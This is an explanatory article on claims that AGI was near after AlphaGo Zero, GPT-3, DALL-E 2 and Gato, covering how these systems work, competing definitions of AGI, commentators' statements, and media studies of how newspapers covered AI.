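# Claims that AGI is near since AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and DALL-E, and how researchers describe the gap to human cognition

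## What were AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and DALL-E, and what does AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies aim to build it. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, partly because they disagree about what would count. Since 2017, a series of striking systems has led to claims that AGI is close, and in September 2026 the American company OpenAI suggested that it may have arrived. Other researchers have argued that these systems lack something basic to human thought. The earlier part of this debate involved AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go; GPT-3, which continues a piece of text; and DALL-E, which makes pictures from captions.

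### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from games between people, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It started from random moves and learned by playing itself, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*.

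The core of the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers (its parameters). The network takes in the stones on the board and the recent history of the position. It puts out a probability for each possible move, written p, and a single number v that estimates whether the player to move will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore continuations, 1,600 of them per move in about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at its own move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game this way and records the winner as z (+1 or −1). Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make the following quantity small, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

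l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network predicts the winner poorly, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters from becoming too large. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better training targets.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the 2016 match with Lee. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a version that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

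Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it, which suggested to them that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from the human one. AlphaGo Zero also mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

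The phrase "without human knowledge" needs qualifying, because DeepMind gave the program the complete rules, which the search uses to simulate moves. DeepMind also supplied a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board and the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Silver and colleagues list these as the items an engineer would have to replace for a different game. They add that the method applies most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's win is the other's loss and both players see everything. AlphaGo Zero outputs only Go moves.

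### GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It takes in up to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, which is how GPT-3 writes sentences, answers and translations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About three-fifths of that text came from a filtered archive of the web, and the rest from selected web pages, books and English Wikipedia.

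GPT-3 was built mostly like its predecessor, GPT-2, but was much larger. Before it, researchers usually had to retrain a language model on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, they could type an instruction and perhaps 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this "few-shot" learning.

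GPT-3's results at launch were strong but uneven. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given worked examples, against a previous best of 68%. It scored 71.2% on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, ahead of a system that could look answers up. On Natural Questions, another question set, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a much smaller model with special training. Human judges found it hard to tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by people.

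"Few-shot" counts only the examples in the prompt, but GPT-3 has already processed hundreds of billions of tokens during training. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from training, which matters for any comparison with human learning. They also tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in the filter left some in. Their own check found that this had little effect on most, but not all, of the tests.

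### DALL-E and DALL-E 2

OpenAI next built DALL·E, which treats pictures as if they were text. The launch post, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), described it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a separate network to compress a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, each with 8,192 possible values. This turns a picture into a string of 1,024 symbols that can follow its caption in a single stream. The main network learned to predict these streams one symbol at a time, using 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. Given only a caption, it predicts the picture codes, and the compression network turns them back into an image.

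In a comparison with an earlier system, human judges voting in groups of five picked DALL-E's image as more realistic 90% of the time and as the better match to the caption 93.3% of the time. DALL-E's images were selected from 512 made for each caption, which a second model, CLIP, ranked by how well they matched the text. OpenAI's launch post also showed the top 32 of 512. The post disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the gallery would have overestimated what a single attempt produced.

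DALL-E 2, from April 2022, works differently. It relies on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to turn images and captions into lists of numbers (embeddings) in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, puts the training set at roughly 650 million pairs of images and captions. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) split the job in two. A "prior" takes the caption y and produces a plausible image embedding z, and a "decoder" then produces a picture x from that embedding and, optionally, the caption:

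P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. It produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two more networks enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. The team reported that the pictures were about as good as those from GLIDE, another recent OpenAI system, and more varied.

AlphaGo Zero produces Go moves, GPT-3 produces text and DALL-E produces pictures. Whether any of them was a step towards AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

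### What people mean by AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Mark Gubrud's discussion of automated warfare. Around 2002, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived and popularized it. Its early users were a small group who thought their field had given up on its original ambition. Goertzel told Scientific American in September 2026 that, in those early days, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines struck others as "a nutcase" (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

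Legg and the theorist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. It sets no threshold for AGI, and nobody can compute the score exactly. It still helps explain why AlphaGo Zero is a poor candidate for AGI, since its skill covers one environment.

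OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this standard without thinking at all like a person, and one that answered every exam question correctly could still fall short because it lacked autonomy.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten areas, each worth 10% of an "AGI score": general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The paper leaves out physical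 skills and specialist job knowledge, and describes its subject as human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The theory behind the test is older than the dispute about AI, so it was not devised to support either side. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, someone still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests to machines. Different weights would change the 57%, but neither model would pass, because the definition requires parity in every area.

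People can agree about what GPT-4 can do and still disagree widely about how close it is to AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay declaring that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds that view, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". By that standard GPT-4 is AGI, and presumably GPT-3 is too. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 is about a quarter of the way there. A group at Google DeepMind took an intermediate position in 2023, proposing a scale on which chatbots of that generation count as "emerging" AGI, roughly on a par with an unskilled person.

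The meaning has also shifted over time. Musser describes how people have come to treat generality and superhuman ability as the same thing, though they are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Some researchers add a condition about how a system gets its abilities. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than a person from far less reading.

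### Superintelligence, singularity and hype

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The singularity is a supposed point after which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee its course. The usual argument connecting both terms to AGI is that an AGI could do AI research and build a better successor, which could then do the same. Each step is a separate prediction, so someone who expects AGI in five years may doubt that rapid self-improvement would follow. A headline about the singularity may be based only on a claim about AGI.

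Hype ordinarily means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines it more strictly for AI research, as any claim about performance or capability, or any description of a system, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means properly designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, described in words that fit what the researchers measured. A team can report that its model does well on a multiple-choice test, but it is hype to say on that basis that the model "understands language".

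Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology attract money and people to it, call something hype when strong language comes with rising attention. They don't consider whether the claim is true, so their verdict can differ from Thais's. An excited front page about the 100–0 result would be hype by their test, though the result was solid. An unsupported claim about machine reasoning in a paper that nobody reads would count only for Thais. Her examples include the 2017 description of DeepMind's Go program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge". Her objection to "without human knowledge" seems fair, given what DeepMind built in. Her objection to "superhuman" is harder to sustain for Go, because the match results support the word.

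### Three kinds of limit

The people who answer such claims often say that AI "cannot" do something, and the word has at least three senses.

A current limit is a failure of today's systems. For example, OpenAI wrote in its launch post for DALL-E that as a caption includes more objects, the system "is prone to confusing the associations between the objects and their colors". Anyone can check a statement like this, and the next model may make it out of date.

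A method limit is the claim that a given approach can never succeed at something. Brown and colleagues quote critics who wrote in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", after noting that doubling the size of a language model had added only 1.5% on the LAMBADA test. GPT-3 then beat the previous best on that test by 8 points without any worked examples, and Brown and colleagues replied that scaling was still promising. The result weakened the critics' evidence, but one test score cannot settle where scaling eventually leads.

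An in-principle limit applies to every possible computer. One example is the claim that human understanding is not a computation, so no computer will ever have it. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of a view of this type. Mistakes made by DALL-E or GPT-3 don't support such a claim, because it also covers machines that nobody has built yet. Supporting it requires an argument about computation itself.

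## Who said AGI was near when these systems appeared?

Few of the named people who commented on AlphaGo Zero in 2017, or on GPT-3 in 2020, said that AGI was near. Most called the systems a step forward or warned that they could do less than they seemed to, and some of the warnings came from the heads of the companies that built them. The boldest claims came in the spring of 2022, after OpenAI released DALL-E 2 and DeepMind released a system called Gato.

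### AlphaGo Zero, 2017 and 2018

Silver and Hassabis did not mention AGI in the post that announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. They wrote that AI researchers had long wanted algorithms that reach superhuman performance "in the most challenging domains with no human input", and called the program a significant step in that direction. They also called it a "critical step" towards AI that multiplies human ingenuity and helps people with important problems, but added that it was "still early days". They hoped to use similar techniques on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials, a category that excludes much of what people do every day.

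Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was bolder in the press. TechRadar's *AlphaGo Zero AI teaches itself to play Go better than any human* quoted him calling AlphaGo a "big step" towards general-purpose algorithms. A general-purpose algorithm usually means a learning method that engineers can reuse on different problems. Such a method falls well short of AGI, since each round of training may produce a program with a single skill. But DeepMind's founders had set out to create AGI, and a reader who knew that could easily take the remark as a claim about AGI.

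Hassabis himself told reporters that the technique was ready for "some real problems even though we're obviously a long way from full AI", according to the BBC's *Google DeepMind* (2017). Meyer (2017) reported the remark in the last sentence of a Fortune article, *Google's New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone*.

Other reports followed the same pattern. In *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*, a story for the news agency AFP, Le Roux (2017) described a "major step towards the rise of machines" with superhuman abilities and used the subheading "Beginning of the end?". Below that subheading, Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan, who had written a commentary on the result for Nature, answered no, saying that AlphaGo Zero was "extremely limited" in its knowledge and abilities compared with people and even other animals.

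Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) made a larger claim in its own voice, that freeing AI from human knowledge "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". The reasoning is that a program trained to imitate people can at best imitate them well, a point Singh also made to the magazine, so a program that doesn't imitate them has no such limit. This is right for Go, but AlphaGo Zero could do without human games only because the rules of Go determined the winner each time with almost no effort. Tasks without an easy and reliable way to judge the result, such as writing a good essay, still need human judgement. The article also reported that the method is effective mainly where there are a great many possibilities and the aim is to find the best one.

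The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* ran under the line "Learning to play Go is only the start". Hassabis told the paper that the approach could help with any problem that amounts to an intelligent search through an enormous number of possibilities, naming protein folding, candidate medicines and chemical reactions. The strongest claim in Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* was "another step toward a kind of general knowledge", but its writer also noted that Go is a confined problem with rules and a clear ending, and asked how a person wins in poetry.

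The BBC gave the most careful press verdict on AlphaGo Zero. Its reporter had complained earlier that week about a "tidal wave of AI hype" in his inbox, but he described the system as peer-reviewed science and a real advance. He wrote that the machine could "by some definitions" think for itself, though he saw few signs that it would take people's jobs or make humanity obsolete.

Academic researchers mostly talked about what kind of game Go is. In *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, written at the University of Queensland that October, Goodhill called Go "a tightly constrained game of perfect information". He argued that AlphaGo Zero needed millions of accurately simulated games, while many real problems take too much computing to simulate or have rules that nobody can state clearly enough to simulate. He still considered the program an important step because it had learned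 without human examples, but he thought many more problems had to be solved to reach general-purpose AI.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told Le Roux that DeepMind had shown how to make software that engineers can turn into an expert in one field or another, "but it does not become generally intelligent". He said that people had come up with the ideas that made AlphaGo Zero better than its predecessor, and that he would start to worry when software did that. Sandberg's test is more useful than most of what people said that week because observers can check whether it has been met.

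Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, drew a more alarming lesson without calling the program close to AGI. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI." "Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden rise in an AI system's abilities, which he had debated for years with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected gradual progress because an AI would need a large stock of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, supplied by many companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to Yudkowsky to count against each of these points. It got stronger even though its design discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game, one laboratory built it, and the design was simpler than before. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to being far out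 of reach.

He argued that if progress can be this fast without general intelligence, there is less reason to expect it to be slow once general intelligence arrives. This argument is about speed and gives no date. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, which weakens his argument considerably. One powerful tool for one type of problem is weak evidence about how many more tools a system would need to do most human work, which is what he and Hanson disagreed about.

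Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was also alarmed. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) reported that, when he discussed AlphaGo at the SXSW festival in Texas in March 2018, he said that AI "scares the hell out of me" and that "the rate of improvement is exponential". Preliasco described the fear that a machine that learned general problem-solving the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go would be a superintelligence and could then improve itself. But Goodhill and Sandberg had said that nobody knew how to get from Go to general problem-solving, and rapid progress in one game is little evidence about that step.

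By the end of 2018 Hassabis was again stressing how far off AGI was. "There's still much further to go," he told VentureBeat in early December at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, a long extract from the same article, includes his reason. He said board games are "quite easy in some ways" because a program can learn exactly how each move changes the position. In the real world it's much harder to predict the effects of an action, which a system must do in order to plan. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern neural networks, raised a second difficulty in the article. Systems like AlphaGo learn from rewards, such as a point for winning, and he thought these signals were too "wimpy" to teach very much.

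### GPT-3, 2020

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Silver told reporters that its success showed algorithms mattered much more than computing power or data. GPT-3 drew attention for nearly the opposite reason, since OpenAI had made an existing design over a hundred times larger.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 drew little public attention when it was published in May 2020. Excitement came in July, after the company had begun letting selected people try the model. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review, collected some of their Twitter posts. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, wrote that using it "feels like seeing the future". The artist Mario Klingemann typed a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a comic story about Twitter, roughly in Jerome's style. Sharif Shameem, a web developer,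 had the model write code for web-page layouts from descriptions like "a button that looks like a watermelon". John Carmack, a video game programmer, said its almost accidental ability to write code gave him "a slight shiver". These four posts express surprise at the model or show its usefulness, and none mentions AGI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then tried to calm the excitement. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he tweeted, adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He wrote that AI would change the world, but that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse".

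MIT Technology Review was harsher. Its subheading said that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence", and the article compared the model to a vast scrapbook that glues together snippets of text from the internet. As evidence, it cited GPT-3's ridiculous errors and said that even its good passages read like cut-and-paste work. These faults in one model in one summer show a current limit, but the subheading predicts a limit of the whole method, which needs more support. The article also conceded that what goes on inside GPT-3 "isn't clear", which is hard to reconcile with its definite account of how the model works.

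Hardly anyone knew how typical GPT-3's impressive examples were. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, asked a version of the model to reply to essays that philosophers had written about it, and the reply included an argument that intelligent behaviour need not involve reasoning. He disclosed, as Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reported that August, that he had replaced some sentences with second attempts by the model and then published only the two most interesting of the complete replies. He still thought the result remarkable, but said that a serious assessment would need many trials per task, without selecting among the results, and that most researchers lacked the access to do it. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a persistent critic of such systems, had repeatedly asked OpenAI for access and not received it.

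The Guardian drew the same objection in September 2020, when it published an opinion piece arguing that people have nothing to fear from AI, under a headline saying that a robot had written the entire article. In a note beneath it, the editors explained that GPT-3 had produced eight essays from their instructions, and that they had combined the best parts of each, cutting lines and paragraphs and changing the order in places. They said this took less time than editing many human contributors. Critics answered that the headline credited the machine with the editors' work. The journalist Martin Robbins likened it to pasting together lines from his spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed Hamlet. Any editor cuts and rearranges, so the editing alone doesn't discredit the piece. But the Guardian could have printed one draft uncut, and by choosing among eight it hid how often GPT-3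 goes wrong and whether it can sustain an argument from beginning to end, which readers would need to know to judge it.

In July, the AI researcher Delip Rao (2020) tried to work out whose excitement was worth listening to in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*. He uses "hype" to mean talking up a technology, deservedly or not, and "−hype" to mean talking it down. He sorts people by which of the two they do and by how well they know the technology.

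| | Talks it up | Talks it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows it well** | Its creators; people who see uses for it; researchers who hope it will unblock their own work; a few who "see the light" before there is much evidence | People whom earlier promises disappointed; people too attached to their previous work; people who find it too slow or expensive today |
| **Knows it less well** | Investors; people whom it lets do something for the first time; people showing off that they have access; futurists | Cynics and contrarians; people who repost whatever their side says |

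Based on the grid, Rao would ignore the bottom right corner and listen to the bottom left with some skepticism. He thinks the useful information is in the top row, on both sides, so he disagreed with colleagues who simply dismissed GPT-3 as "hype". He had made that mistake himself in 2012 and 2013, when he failed to see how much neural networks had changed image recognition.

The typology also helps explain Altman's tweet. On Rao's account, OpenAI said little directly about GPT-3 and instead gave early access to people it trusted, whose videos became "billboards" for the product. As far as he could tell, many of the early videos came from alumni of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and many showed selected results. A chief executive can sound modest while other people do the advertising. Rao admitted that he didn't know whether OpenAI had planned it that way. He had not used the model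 himself when he wrote, so his own place on the grid is not entirely clear.

That July, he also mentioned people who were claiming "sentience and general intelligence" for GPT-3, which he considered clueless or irresponsible, but he did not name them.

In an email published that month in Marginal Revolution's *The case against the import of GPT-3*, Agustin Lebron wrote that the more closely people worked on such systems, the less they expected GPT-3 to replace workers or lead to AGI. He pointed to OpenAI's leaders, who he said were "pumping the brakes pretty hard". He argued that GPT-3 was "clearly a dead-end" on the way to AGI because its design was three years old and OpenAI had only made three of its dimensions bigger. He also took the GPT-3 paper to mean that OpenAI was close to the limit of what it could train.

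The pattern is Lebron's impression from tweets and from friends in machine learning. His reading of the GPT-3 paper has some basis, since Brown and colleagues warned that scaling up such models might eventually run into limits. But GPT-3 was not literally an end-point, since OpenAI went on to build GPT-4 and GPT-5, though that doesn't settle whether this approach leads to AGI. Marginal Revolution's blogger remained "bullish" about GPT-3.

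In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* excerpted in November 2020, Hinton said: "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Deep learning, the method that produced GPT-3, means training neural networks with many layers. But Hinton expected the field to need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" first. His example was the transformer, the 2017 design on which GPT-3 is based. Lebron, by contrast, had taken the design's age as a sign that the field was stuck. Hinton did not say when the other breakthroughs would come.

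### DALL-E 2 and Gato, 2022

When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Altman published a blog post that was mainly about work and gave no date for AGI. He wrote that people had expected machines to take over physical labour first, then office work and perhaps one day creative work, but he now thought the order might be the reverse. He took this as a reminder of how hard it is to predict AI.

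DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, set off the sharper exchange about whether AGI was near. It was a single neural network that could caption pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Earlier systems of this kind, including AlphaGo Zero, needed a separately trained network for each skill. Gato had several hundred skills, which went some way towards the breadth that Sandberg had found missing in 2017.

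Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, took Gato as a sign that the main problem was solved. "The game is over," he wrote on Twitter, replying to a columnist who saw Gato as a reason to think AGI might never come. He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data, and that doing so would deliver AGI. He set no date, but his claim was stronger than any of DeepMind's or OpenAI's public statements about AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3 described above, because he was saying that researchers already had the right method. Hassabis had said in 2018 that there was much further to go, and Hinton had said in 2020 that the field still lacked some ideas.

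Later the same month, Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. He did not define AGI, and he did not say in the tweet which system, if any, had persuaded him. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that there would be no AGI by then, and Musk did not take the bet.

Marcus replied at greater length soon afterwards in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. He quoted "the game is over" without naming de Freitas and replied that it was "far from over". He wrote that machines might one day be as smart as people or smarter, but that AI that can "understand the true meanings of articles and videos", or cope with unexpected obstacles, was "likely decades away". This standard is demanding and explicit, so his claim is easier to check than those of the two men he was answering.

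He argued that the field was still stuck on the same two problems, reliability and unusual circumstances, that he and other academics had pointed out for years. DALL-E 2 confused a red cube on a blue cube with a blue cube on a red one, and GPT-3 wrote fluent nonsense about the benefits of eating socks. Gato did reasonably well on all the tasks DeepMind reported, but rarely as well as other systems of the time.

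Marcus also showed the three captions that Gato ranked highest for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. The first was correct, and the other two described players who were not in the picture. He concluded that the system "has no idea what is actually in the picture", but one photograph with a correct top caption is weak evidence for that.

De Freitas and Marcus disagree about what such errors mean. If the errors shrink steadily as models grow, de Freitas is right that the remaining work is mostly a matter of scale. If the same kinds of error persist in every larger model, that supports Marcus's view that the method is missing something and that the field needs basic research into systems that can learn and reason at once. Neither could settle this in 2022 because nobody had yet built the models needed to test it.

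Marcus also complained that the largest AI teams now worked for corporations, which had taken to "publication by press release", so outsiders knew only what the firms wanted them to know. The dispute over access to GPT-3 gives his complaint some support, but AlphaGo Zero does not fit it, since DeepMind published that work in Nature after peer review.

### Sorting the statements

| | AlphaGo Zero, 2017–18 | GPT-3, 2020 | DALL-E 2 and Gato, 2022 |
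|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI is near, or the method is in hand** | Nobody named above | Unnamed people on Twitter, according to Rao | De Freitas (no date); Musk (by 2029) |
| **A step on the way** | Hassabis; Discover | Altman ("a very early glimpse") | |
| **Much less than it seems** | Singh; Sandberg; Goodhill; Hassabis | Altman; MIT Technology Review; Lebron | Marcus |

Hassabis and Altman each appear twice because each described his company's system as progress towards something very large and, in the same week or the same tweet, warned that it was nowhere near that yet. Readers could get opposite impressions depending on which half a journalist quoted.

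In remarks from 2017 and 2018, Yudkowsky and Musk worried about how fast AI was improving but gave no date for AGI. Hinton said in an interview that he thought deep learning would eventually lead to AGI, but he didn't say how soon.

Nobody quoted here used the word "singularity". Yudkowsky's "foom" and Preliasco's description of a superintelligence that improves itself express the idea, but both concern what would follow if a machine became generally capable. The developers of AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 didn't mention or predict a singularity in their statements about those systems.

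## Did news coverage present AGI as near?

News coverage mostly did not present AGI as near, according to media scholars who have studied it. They collect the articles about AI that certain outlets published over a fixed period and record what each one contains. In the studies that looked for AGI, very few articles mentioned it. Many articles described AI products favourably and used the companies behind them as sources. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more articles focused on danger.

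### Three American newspapers in the year of DALL-E 2

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the most detailed count of news coverage, using the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. That year included the releases of DALL-E 2 and Gato, de Freitas's claim that the game was over, and a public argument about whether a Google chatbot was sentient.

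The researchers searched a newspaper database for articles filed under artificial intelligence and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students then coded the articles on 40 points, such as whether an article described benefits or costs, whom it quoted, and whether it was about the present or the future. They counted a benefit even if the writer called it only possible. To check consistency, the researchers compared the students' coding of a subset of the articles. Agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

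Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Only benefits were mentioned in 18%, and only costs in 15%. The balance varied a lot by newspaper, and even more by whether the article quoted someone at a company or university who had a stake in the AI product under discussion.

| | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
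| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quotes only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quotes invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quotes no invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Coverage of AI in the sample was positive overall because of the Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the articles. The other two papers were not positive overall. Taken together, 46% of their articles were mainly about costs and 34% mainly about benefits.

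The students also looked for hype rhetoric, because an article can favour a product without predicting AGI. The researchers defined hype rhetoric as extremely positive or grandiose expectations, such as calling AI revolutionary or comparing it to the mastery of fire. Only a small number of articles used such language, usually in a sentence or two that came from somebody invested in the product.

Disappointment was more common. A New York Times article about Watson, IBM's question-answering system, called it "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". The Wall Street Journal ran plenty of good news about products, but also articles mainly about how AI had been oversold. The drawback that writers mentioned most often, in 53% of articles, was that AI doesn't work well enough. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned possible massive job losses, and only a few mentioned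 a threat to humanity's existence.

The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent from the three newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues don't say how often the terms appeared, but they report that writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. In a June 2022 Washington Post article, for example, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both led Google's work on AI ethics, urged scientists to build models for particular tasks "rather than claiming they're creating über-intelligence". In interviews by other researchers, AI experts had said they wanted the public to hear more about narrow AI and less about fantasies of superintelligence, which was already mostly the case in these newspapers.

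Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present and only five articles were entirely about the future, which also counts against the idea that the coverage was announcing AGI. Still, 41% compared the present with the future at some point, and the great majority of those predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects. A regular reader would probably have come away expecting better products, but not a machine that matches people at most things.

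The year may not be typical, though. The number of articles about AI in the three papers began to climb around 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared. The students coded articles from the low period between the peak and that rise. Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their newspapers, especially the Times and the Post, may be more critical than other outlets. Their results are good evidence about coverage in spring 2022, when DALL-E 2 appeared, but weak evidence about 2017 or 2023.

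### Does the source set the tone?

The largest gap in the study is between articles that quoted only invested sources, of which 71% (37 of 52) were mainly positive, and articles that quoted none, of which 12% (5 of 41) were. Articles that quoted researchers and engineers outside companies still leaned positive, 43% to 34%, partly because, according to Vicsek and colleagues, many of these people were describing tools they were building. Only 14% of articles that quoted politicians or officials were mainly positive. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of them mainly about costs.

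These figures don't prove that the sources caused the tone. The choice of story may explain both, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and one investigating a faulty system will call its critics. The group of 41 also combines articles that quote only outsiders with articles that quote nobody, which probably include opinion columns.

Reporters also shaped the coverage. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only people invested in AI still focused mainly on its downsides, because the journalists added their own criticism. The New York Times did this in 38% of such articles and the Wall Street Journal in 7%. A gap that large suggests that quoting a company does not automatically lead to praise.

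Articles that quoted only people with a stake were almost four times as likely to include a statement that things would get better as articles that quoted only people with no stake. This finding is the most relevant to AGI, because a claim that AGI is near is a statement about the future.

British researchers had noticed the dependence on companies earlier. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting by six outlets. According to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*, the sample was 760 articles. Wolfson College, Cambridge, in *Making Robots Public* (2019), lists the outlets as the Telegraph, the Daily Mail with its website, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired.

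Nearly 60% of the UK articles studied were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, ranging from running shoes to brain preservation. People from companies made up 33% of the individual sources and academics 17%. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the findings, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), reports the 33% as a third of all articles rather than of individual sources, which is a stronger claim.

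The same summary reports that 12% of the articles mentioned Musk, who was by then warning loudly about AI. Those mentions could concern his warnings, his cars or his money, so the figure doesn't show how many articles predicted AGI. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen mainly objected that outlets presented AI as a competent answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Such coverage oversold separate products, which is different from presenting AGI as near.

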